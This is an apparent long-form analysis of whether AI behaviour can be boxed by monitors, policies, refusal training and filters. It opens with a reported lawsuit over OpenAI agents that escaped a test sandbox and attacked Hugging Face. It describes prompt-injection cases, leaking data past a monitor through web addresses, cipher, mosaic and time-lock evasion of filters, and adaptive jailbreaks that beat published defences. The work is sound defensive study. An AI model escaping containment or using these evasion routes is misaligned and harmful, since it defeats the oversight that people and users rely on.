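On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company deliberately omits or removes its public models' safeguards during such experiments, and that it missed signs in the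 weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

This was clearly a security breach for Hugging Face, but who the attacker was is less clear. Bonta largely avoids the question by writing of "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", and so holds the company responsible whether or not its agents count as adversaries.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also described the company's efforts since then to address "misaligned model activity". His reply may help OpenAI if its precautions were as good as other companies', but it also gives Bonta some support, because a problem that every lab has identified is easier to foresee.

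The suit relies on two laws, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance provisions concern interference with rights that a community shares. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the court can compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises. Bonta alleges that the company promised robust monitoring and secure sandboxes, then failed to follow its own policies. A judge could find those statements misleading without deciding how strong a sandbox ought to be.

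According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap is relevant to the claim that OpenAI misled the public. The total is weaker evidence that the July attack was foreseeable, because only incidents before the attack could have served as warnings. It would also help to know how many tests OpenAI ran, since 80 failures in 1,000 tests would suggest much weaker containment than 80 in ten million.

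Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, on grounds including negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be responsible even if it was careful, so matching the rest of the industry's precautions would be less of a defence.

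California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged practices. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would come to $400,000. Counting another way, such as by the number of customers misled, could produce a far larger sum. Bonta also wants binding orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. A judge writing such an order would need to specify what OpenAI's test environments must prevent, in enough detail for someone to check compliance.

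## What would a box around behaviour have to state and enforce?

Boxing a model's behaviour means writing a rule as precise as that court order, then having a program check each action against that rule before the action takes effect. Computer security researchers have studied both tasks since the early 1970s, when the untrusted party was a person at a terminal. They worked out what an enforcement program needs and, later, which rules it cannot enforce.

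### The reference monitor and least privilege

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson (1972) reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that the computers on sale offered limited protection against accidents and almost none against a "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to reach other people's data. Operating systems ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and much of that code could read or change anything in memory. A flaw anywhere in this privileged code could give a malicious user access to other people's data, and nobody could check all of the code.

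Anderson proposed making the access decisions in a small separate component, the reference monitor. When a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a record of what that user may do. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism:

- It must always be invoked, even for requests from the operating system.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it and be sure that it is correct.

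A trained refusal meets none of these conditions because it is only a learned tendency spread across billions of weights. A filter does better, since engineers can route every reply through it and prevent the main model from altering it. But many filters are themselves language models, so they fail the third condition. The ordinary program that runs an agent's commands is a more promising place for a monitor, because it can be short and the commands have a fixed structure.

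Anderson warned that a reference monitor only contains programs and doesn't define what "secure" means. The designers first have to write down how people will use the system, what threat they expect and who may do what.

The best known of the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) is least privilege, which holds that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. An assistant that summarises email should therefore have permission to read messages but not to send them. If a message contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the attempt fails even if the model tries to comply.

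Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended listing what a program may do and refusing everything else. If the designer forgets to permit something harmless, users will soon complain, but a failure to forbid something harmful may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. Listing what is allowed works well for an agent with twenty commands but is much harder for a chatbot, because nobody can list all the acceptable answers unless the range is very narrow, such as the titles of a bank's leaflets.

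### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a perfectly built monitor could enforce. His monitor watches one run of a program and stops it if the next step would break the rule. The monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs.

Let P be the set of runs that a rule allows. Write σ for a run, which may be finite or endless, and σ[..i] for its first i steps. The monitor can enforce the rule only if

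for every run σ outside P, there is a step i such that, for every continuation τ, the run σ[..i]τ is also outside P.

Every violation of the rule must become certain after a finite number of steps, whatever the program does next. "Never delete a file" meets this condition because the first deletion breaks the rule permanently.

Computer scientists call such rules "safety properties", but "safety" here doesn't mean freedom from harm. A rule that would save lives may not be a safety property, and "Never use the letter q" is one even though breaking it hurts nobody.

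Even a safety property may be unenforceable, because the monitor must also be able to prevent the step that breaks it. The rule "nobody waits more than ten seconds for an answer" is broken at a definite moment, but a monitor can't stop time from passing.

Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends this theory to agents, with a gate that checks each tool call before it takes effect. One of Ray's examples is a daily limit on payments to any one recipient. The gate adds up each recipient's payments for the day and allows a new payment only if the total stays within the limit. With a $500 limit, it would allow a $300 payment and then refuse a $250 payment to the same person on the same day. Ray proves that a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties whose permitted histories it can recognise with the memory it has, provided that it gets correct answers to any question the rule depends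 on.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant can read its owner's private files, read web pages and send email. The owner worries that a web page will contain a hidden instruction to send a private file to a stranger. She sets a rule that once the assistant has read both a private file and a web page, it needs her approval for every email.

To enforce the rule, the monitor has to remember only whether the assistant has read a private file and whether it has read a web page. That gives four states:

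| Read so far | Reads a private file | Reads a web page | Sends without approval | Sends with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Move to "Private" | Move to "Web" | Allow | Allow |
| Private | Stay | Move to "Both" | Allow | Allow |
| Web | Move to "Both" | Stay | Allow | Allow |
| Both | Stay | Stay | **Block** | Allow |

Schneider calls this kind of device a security automaton. It starts in the "Neither" state, and the monitor looks up each action before the assistant can carry it out. Sending mail never changes the state.

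In an allowed run, the owner asks the assistant to tell a client when her train arrives and then send him a contract. The assistant reads the timetable on a web page, which moves the automaton to "Web", and emails the arrival time without needing approval. It then opens the contract, which moves the automaton to "Both". The owner reviews and approves the message with the contract, and the assistant sends it.

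In one run, the owner asks how her pay compares with the average for her job. The assistant opens her payslip ("Private") and then a web page of salary figures ("Both"). The page contains a hidden instruction to email the payslip to a stranger. The assistant tries to send it without approval, and the monitor blocks the message. The monitor doesn't need to detect the hidden instruction or identify why the assistant tried to send the file.

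The rule also blocks a lot of harmless mail. After the assistant has read both kinds of material, even "I'm running ten minutes late" needs approval, and an owner who gets thirty such requests a day may stop reading them.

It misses some harmful mail too. In the "Private" state, the assistant can send the payslip to the wrong person by mistake. An attacker's text can also reach the assistant without a web page, for instance in a document that someone sent the owner and she saved with her private files.

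Finally, the rule depends on what counts as sending. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the designer has to find them all. The assistant could put the payslip figures in the address of a web page it requests. The website's owner would receive the figures, but the monitor would record only that the assistant had read a page.

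### Three rules that don't fit

The owner may want a different rule, that the assistant's mail does not depend on her private files. Suppose a friend invites her to dinner on Friday, her private diary says she will be in hospital that day, and the assistant replies "Sorry, no". If the assistant would have declined whatever the diary said, the reply reveals nothing about it. But if the assistant would have accepted had the diary been empty, the friend has learned that she is busy. The monitor records the same run in both cases, and could tell them apart only by comparing that run with one that never happened.

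Computer scientists call this kind of rule noninterference. In the version that Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give for deterministic systems, T is the set of all runs a system can produce. The system passes if

for every run t in T, there is a run t′ in T that has no secret inputs and the same public events as t.

They also describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, with nothing to determine which. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer removes the first two options, the program always outputs the secret. Every run of the new program was also a possible run of the old one, so a monitor that accepts every run of the old program must also accept every run of the new one, even though the new one leaks the secret.

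A designer can enforce a stricter rule instead. For example, a ban on all mail after the assistant opens a private file would keep the file's contents out of the mail, but it would also block many harmless messages. Schneider notes that monitors which claim to prevent information flow all work this way. The computer scientist Butler Lampson gave the name "confinement problem" to the wider task of letting a program use data without passing it on.

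Another option is to run the agent more than once. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes MELON, a system that repeats a run with the user's request hidden and compares the agent's actions. If the agent still tries to make the same payment, for example, the instruction probably came from something it read. Schneider's monitor can't make this comparison because it observes only one run. But a language model's answers vary by chance, so comparing two runs can't prove where the instruction came from.

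A monitor also can't enforce a rule that the task gets finished. However long the assistant has been working, it might still finish, so failure never becomes certain. Clarkson and Schneider classify a similar rule, that every request eventually gets a response, as a liveness property, meaning one that requires something good to happen.

A deadline is of limited help because a monitor can enforce it by stopping the assistant, but can't make the assistant competent enough to finish the task. For example, if the rule is that the assistant must never take 100 actions without finishing, the monitor can halt it after 99, which satisfies the rule but leaves the task undone.

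A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay an action. In Ray's example, every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A monitor can guarantee this by holding the payment until the confirmation is ready. A gate that can only allow or refuse each payment can't, because the money has gone before the confirmation is due. *Kairos* (2026) proposes a staging area where an agent's effects wait until the monitor releases or refuses them. The monitor has to tell the agent about a refusal, so that the agent doesn't carry on as if the payment had gone through. Delay is less useful when the agent needs the result straight away, such as a reply to an email.

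The third rule is "do not mislead the reader". It fits Schneider's definition, since an email breaks the rule at a definite moment. But Schneider's automata require tests that a program can always carry out on the current step, and the monitor can't tell whether an email is misleading. Suppose the assistant writes to a house buyer that the roof was repaired in March. The email doesn't show whether that is true, and even a true sentence may mislead a buyer who doesn't know that the roof leaked again in April.

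Ray makes a similar distinction among rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can check a spending limit, or a rule to send nothing after the user withdraws access. But "never email personal information to an unapproved address" depends on what counts as personal information, and only a fallible judge can decide that. The designer then has to balance missing violations against blocking harmless messages. Ray shows that, for a single decision, the available information limits how good this trade-off can be, and that combining several judges with the same information can't overcome that limit. Whether trained models judge meaning accurately is therefore a separate question from how well a monitor enforces their verdicts.

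In some settings, a designer can give the box the missing facts. *ConfGuard*, which is for agents that plan machine maintenance, checks whether a value in a tool call is physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine, so it could reject a repair order that relies on an impossible temperature. Nobody has a comparable model of what a house buyer would find misleading.

### How well do written policies work on agents?

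Several recent systems put a monitor between an agent and its tools. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a small language for writing the monitor's rules. Each rule consists of a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, the monitor can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. It can also stop the agent, take a predefined action or ask a language model to reconsider. That last response isn't boxing, because the result again depends on a model's output.

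Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe code. In their detailed results, the agent tried to run code in 422 cases and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. People who inspected the flagged programs judged 58 of them harmless and let them run.

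With the rules, a simulated household robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories. Without them, it completed 79% of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things. One rule let it pour liquid only onto things listed as safe to get wet, such as houseplants. That rule alone prevented 96 hazardous scenarios, including one with a laptop. The robot completed 54% of safe tasks with the rules, down from 59% without them. In a driving simulator, rules from earlier work prevented violations in all eight scenarios.

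Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds, while runs averaged about 10 seconds for the robot and 25 seconds for the coding agent. These results show that such rules add little delay and can cover hazards already described. They are weaker evidence about hazards nobody has thought of, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks.

They also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. When its rules for the robot flagged something, they were right 95.56% of the time, but they caught only 70.96% of the hazards. The model failed to classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe, and it turned a vague instruction about dangerous pouring into a ban on all pouring. Its rules for the coding agent caught 87.26% of risky code, but some protected only the files named in the examples given to the model.

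*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to each task. A policy lists the tools an agent may use and the arguments it may pass to them, such as the recipient of a message, and a monitor blocks any other call. A language model writes the first version of the policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the agent needs more tools. A logic program called an SMT solver checks whether a new policy would allow any tool call that the old one did not. If it would, someone has to approve the change.

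The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name. The change takes effect automatically because it removes permissions. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but the policy doesn't allow the agent to send email, so the monitor blocks the attempt. An attacker might fool the model that writes the policy into requesting that permission, but the solver would detect that the request expands the policy.

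Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB, with little or no loss in the agents' task performance. In these tests, the system approved every expansion of permissions automatically, to simulate a careless user. The results therefore reflect how well a language model chose the permissions and don't measure the protection from requiring approval. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read.

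Progent doesn't stop attacks that use only permitted calls. For example, an attacker might persuade a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several that meet the user's request. Progent also doesn't check the text an agent writes to its user, a gap that *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists among its main limitations.

Text output and tool use are difficult to box for different reasons. A chatbot's reply has only one way out, so a monitor can easily intercept it, but there may be no exact test for whether the reply is acceptable. For an agent that can run programs, a rule such as "do not change this folder" is exact, but it is hard to enforce because there may be hundreds of ways to change the folder. *Kairos* points out that a monitor placed where the agent calls its tools sees only the actions the agent declares. If the agent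 declares that it is running a test script, the monitor would miss an email that the script might send. *Kairos* therefore places its monitor at the boundary of an isolated environment, which all input and output must pass through.

### Who checks the policy?

A monitor that works correctly will still allow an unsafe action if the policy permits it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE, which can enforce a rule much like the one in the worked example. The rule denies any action that sends something outside, may have been influenced by untrusted text and may carry secret data. FORGE's guarantee assumes that the policy matches what the user intended and that the monitor has an accurate record of events.

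*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor can keep an agent within a written contract however the language model behaves, which is what boxing requires. But the proof assumes that the monitor intercepts every relevant effect and identifies each one correctly, so engineers still have to establish both for the actual system.

*Agenra* (2026) uses proofs for the central part of its monitor and doesn't let the agent change the policy or issue approvals. It still gives an example of a correct decision procedure producing the wrong result. The policy might require the agent to send a document to the address in the staff directory. If an attacker has tampered with the directory, the monitor will apply the rule correctly and let the document go to the attacker.

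Policies also get complicated. The one in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules, along with many lists of permitted items and exempt file locations. *Tether* lets a policy's author name a bad outcome, such as a secret leaving the machine, and ask whether any sequence of permitted actions could lead to it. A language model then tries to write a proof that none can, or to find a sequence that does. Naming a bad outcome is often easier than foreseeing how 24 rules will interact, but the check covers only outcomes the author has thought of.

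A box around behaviour therefore needs:

1. A written policy that lists what the model may do for the task at hand, with a default of refusing everything else.
2. A test for each term in the policy that a program can run before the action takes effect. If a term needs judgement, as "personal information" does, the designer has to measure how often the judge is wrong, including when someone is trying to fool it.
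3. Rules that the model can break only at a definite step. If the real aim compares different runs, the designer needs a stricter substitute and an estimate of how much harmless work it will block.
4. A monitor that intercepts every effect, including replies to the user and anything done by programs the agent writes.
5. The ability to stop or hold each action before it becomes irreversible.
6. A place to keep the policy, the record of past actions and the approvals where the model can't change them.
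7. A monitor small enough for people to verify, and a policy they can check for unexpected consequences.
8. Someone other than the model to approve new permissions, with few enough requests that they can read each one.
9. A separate measure of how much useful work the model still completes, because a box that blocked every action would never break a safety property.

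## Can training and filters make a model refuse reliably?

No program can check exactly whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a weapon, so developers mainly rely on training the model to refuse and putting a filter around it.

Refusal training makes a model's reply to a dangerous request much more likely to begin with the words of a refusal than with the words of an answer. The probability of an answer falls but rarely reaches zero. Because the software usually picks each token partly at random, a model that refuses a request once can answer it when asked again.

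A filter reads the request, the reply or both, and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. The developer sets a threshold, and the filter blocks anything that scores above it. Suppose a chemistry teacher's question about chlorine scores 0.30 and a poisoner's disguised request scores 0.25. No threshold will allow the teacher's question and block the poisoner's request. A better filter might give the poisoner's request the higher score, but that score would still be an estimate.

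Refusals and filters can fail separately. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that getting past the model's refusals doesn't disable its separate classifiers, according to SecurityWeek. The company also said that some of the researcher's examples didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information.

### Can a long enough prompt undo refusal training?

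Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether making bad behaviour rare protects a model from users who choose their prompts carefully. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with the remaining weight:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The prompt changes these weights. If it contains sentences that are much more typical of the bad source, the bad source becomes the more likely origin of the text so far, and the model continues in the same way. On average, each such sentence multiplies the odds of the bad source by at least e^β, where β measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart.

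Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They prove that some prompt of the following length, in sentences, brings the model's average score to within ε of the bad source's level:

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

They estimated that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 for Meta's Llama models, and β between 5 and 20. If log 1/α is 18, the odds of the bad source start at about one in 66 million. If β is 5, each sentence multiplies them by about 148, so after four sentences they are about seven to one in its favour. For an ε of 0.1, the formula gives 4.3 sentences. Training that made the bad source a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences, as would generating 1,000 replies and keeping the best-behaved one.

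Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B, a chat model. Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its writing as the prompt. The chat model's behaviour turned bad after about three sentences, as they had predicted, and an opening instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They found that β was about five times higher in the chat model than in the version without refusal training. They conjecture that training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

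α is plausibly above zero, but the theorem also requires the bad source to keep a fixed share of the mixture however long the text gets, and to stay bad whatever the prompt contains. A model that kept returning to good behaviour after each bad sentence wouldn't meet these requirements. Llama 2 apparently came close enough for disagreeableness, but that is weak evidence that a much newer model would meet them for weapons advice.

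The theorem also covers only the model, while a deployed product may have a filter that blocks the prompt. It concerns the model's behaviour rather than its knowledge, so a model whose developer had removed the relevant chemistry from its training data might imitate a poisoner and still give a useless recipe. The theorem is a good reason not to expect refusal training alone to guarantee refusal, but it doesn't establish how much work an attacker would need to do against a real product.

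### Why can't a filter always tell what an answer means?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues made the best-known argument against filters in *LLM Censorship* (2023) and revised it in *Position* (2024). They call it semantic censorship when a developer blocks text for its meaning, and syntactic censorship when the developer blocks it for its form, as with a list of banned words.

A developer may want to block any program that works as malware. Whether a program is malware depends on what it does when it runs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

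No detector can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will delete a user's files. If such a detector existed, an engineer could take any calculation and write a program that runs it, then deletes the files if it finishes. The detector could then be used to determine whether the calculation ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory, and that attackers may not be able to find the undecidable cases reliably. They mention virus detection as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too. But virus scanners also give useful answers in the cases that arise, even though virus detection is undecidable in general. A filter can block every program that it can't classify, though some of those will be harmless. The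 theorem rules out a filter that blocks every harmful program and no harmless ones, but we can't infer from it how often a good filter would be wrong about the programs people request.

Their next argument applies even to short answers. Suppose a user and a model share a code in which each sentence of a cookery book stands for a sentence of a forbidden manual. The filter receives only a recipe. A rule that blocks any text from which the user could recover forbidden content would have to block the recipe too, because the filter can't detect which codes the user has. Any permitted text could stand for a forbidden one under some code, so the filter must either permit all text or block all of it.

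The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user chooses and that the filter checks only the reply. Usually the user has to explain the code in the prompt, where a filter could find it, and Glukhov and colleagues note that their strict result doesn't cover filters that check both the prompt and the reply. Their rule is also very demanding, since it forbids a text merely because a code might exist, whereas a real filter can estimate whether a code is likely.

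Disguise can also make the answers worse, as jailbreaks often do. In Glukhov and colleagues' demonstration, GPT-4-turbo gave dangerous instructions in one simple cipher but wrote nonsense in a close variant. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this loss for two attacks that split up a request and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

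Permitted answers can also be combined into a forbidden one. Parts of a ransomware program have ordinary uses (a backup tool also encrypts files), so a user could request them in separate conversations and assemble them. The filter checks one conversation at a time, and the user can spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models. Glukhov and colleagues call such requests mosaic prompts.

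Even if a filter allows only the replies "yes" and "no", a user can extract a forbidden text by asking for it one binary digit at a time. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight digits per character, would take 16,000 questions. This works only if nothing blocks the user's instructions.

A user of mosaic prompts has to know how the pieces fit together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model reveals nothing by supplying single letters, because only someone who already has the forbidden text knows which letters to ask for. Mosaic prompts therefore probably help an expert in a hurry more than a novice.

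### What if the filter is weaker than the model?

A filter that reads the whole conversation may still lack the computing power to interpret it. Filters have to use less computing power than the models they guard, since a developer with an equally capable and trustworthy filter could use it as the model instead. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can exploit this difference.

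Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In a common version, the solver has to compute r^(2^t) mod n, which means starting with a number r, squaring it t times in a row, and taking the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. As far as cryptographers know, anyone without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, so more computers don't help.

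With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, a solver starts with 2, squares ten times modulo 77 and gets 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can work out that powers of 2 modulo 77 repeat every 60 steps (6 × 10). Since 2^10 is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the answer is 2^4, or 16. In a real puzzle, n is too large to factor and t is enormous.

Ball and colleagues hide a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, then encode the puzzle in the arbitrary choices of wording in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. They prove that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for which this works.

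They also prove that a filter on replies can fail even if it runs for longer than the model does, because whether a reply is harmful can depend on a puzzle that takes longer still to solve. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A chemist can recognise a nerve agent recipe fairly easily. Their own example of a harder case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients.

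Deployed filters are usually weaker than the models they guard, and cryptographers have good reasons to believe in time-lock puzzles. The assumption about the model is less realistic, because Ball and colleagues designed it to find and solve the hidden puzzles. They accept that its behaviour is contrived but reply that contrived flaws have caused real losses. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by using a weakness that had seemed only theoretical.

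The paper's conclusion that intelligence can't be separated from judgment goes further than its theorems, which show that some models can't be filtered from outside. Most real models may not be among them. The result matters most to a company that can see only the text going in and out and has to filter a model it didn't train and doesn't trust. A developer can also read the model's internal activity, which the proofs don't cover.

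### How have defences held up against attackers who adapt?

The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini described a discouraging precedent in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. About ten years earlier, researchers had found that tiny changes to a picture could fool an image classifier. One classifier correctly labelled a photograph as a tabby cat with 88% confidence, but after a change that people could hardly see, it labelled the photograph as guacamole with 99% confidence.

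Researchers later wrote more than 9,000 papers on such attacks, with very limited progress. Carlini described a defence presented at a leading security conference that classified 92% of ordinary images correctly. After he changed one character in the authors' attack code, the defence classified only 5% correctly under attack.

Carlini expects language models to be harder to test than image classifiers. He could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but he doesn't think anyone could do that for a language model. An attacker can calculate which changes to an image's pixels will increase the classifier's error. Text comes in separate tokens, so it can't be adjusted as smoothly, and nobody has a formula for whether a reply explains how to build a bomb. He thinks text might still be easier to defend, because there are far fewer possible inputs.

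Carlini later worked with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere on *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), which tested 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically used fixed lists of old attacks or automated methods not designed for the defence. The new study adapted its attacks to each defence. An automated attacker proposed a prompt, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

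The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two methods that use extra instructions to remind the model of its real task had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, but they let through more than 95% of adaptive ones. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit breaking, the training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful subjects, failed every time. Three of the four filters let through over 90% of attacks, and the other let through 71%.

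MELON, which runs an agent twice and compares its actions, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time against one who did. In a subset of the tests that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the people collectively succeeded in every case.

These results are strong evidence that a defence shouldn't be trusted just because it stopped a list of old attacks. They are weaker evidence of how much work an attack takes, since Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. The automated attacks on filters also used each filter's confidence score, which a real service could hide. Three of the four filters were small classifiers built on BERT, an older language model. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

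### Can a stronger filter do better?

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on most forbidden questions in a subject. They reasoned that a novice trying to make a chemical weapon would need many detailed answers and couldn't check whether they were right, so one lucky answer would be much less useful than a technique that worked reliably.

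Researchers at Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a model generate examples of each. They added translations, paraphrases and versions written in known jailbreak styles, then trained two filters on the results. One filter checks the prompt, and the other updates its score after every token of the reply, so it can stop the model partway through.

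Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get past the prototype filter described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and obtain detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with one technique. According to the post accompanying the paper, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype blocked too many harmless questions and was expensive to run.

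Anthropic then tested a cheaper version of the filters on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The filters cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

In a public trial in February 2025, the filters held for five days. By the seventh day, four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automated grader told participants whether the model's answers were detailed enough, feedback that a real attacker wouldn't have. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have updated them.

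Further tests found a weakness much like the one in Glukhov and colleagues' coding argument. The model could use innocent names for dangerous chemicals, and a filter that saw only the reply couldn't tell what they meant. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a filter that reads the prompt and reply together. To save money, they then added a cheaper first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the stronger filter.

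In the latest version, the first check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the guarded model as it writes. For one example model, a probe needs an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate model. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger filter.

| Version | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic blocked |
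|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and reply read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the latest version, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all eight.

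The latest version saves a lot of computing, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weak. If it were only as strong as the first generation, we would expect 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. This calculation assumes the attempts were independent, which they weren't, and the questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

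Paid volunteers may also miss jailbreaks that specialists find. The volunteers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

These findings are compatible with those of Nasr and colleagues, who asked whether a well-equipped attacker could beat a defence at all. Anthropic's tests mostly measured how hard it was for skilled people to find a technique that works on many questions. The tests suggest that a good filter can make this take tens of hours or more, which would stop many novices but perhaps not a government laboratory. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

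### What do false alarms cost?

Anthropic's post about the latest version, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that it needs roughly 1% more computing and that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation system, it blocked only 0.073% of traffic, so the improvement over the rebuilt system is about a third.

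At a rate of 0.05%, the filter would block 500 of every million requests. If ten of the million came from people who really wanted a weapon, and the filter caught all ten, 490 of the 500 blocked requests (98%) would still come from innocent people. It may be reasonable to block those 490 requests in order to stop the ten, especially if the innocent users can rephrase their questions or get an answer from a weaker model.

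A filter blocks many more harmless requests when the forbidden subject is broader. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The filter sent even people asking about their lab results to a weaker model. In August 2026 the company rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the filter. This cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

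The update still blocked work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Better training data can help a filter distinguish a patient from a poisoner. It helps less in distinguishing a vaccine researcher from an attacker, because both may need to grow the same pathogen and may ask the same questions.

### Restricting the form of the answer

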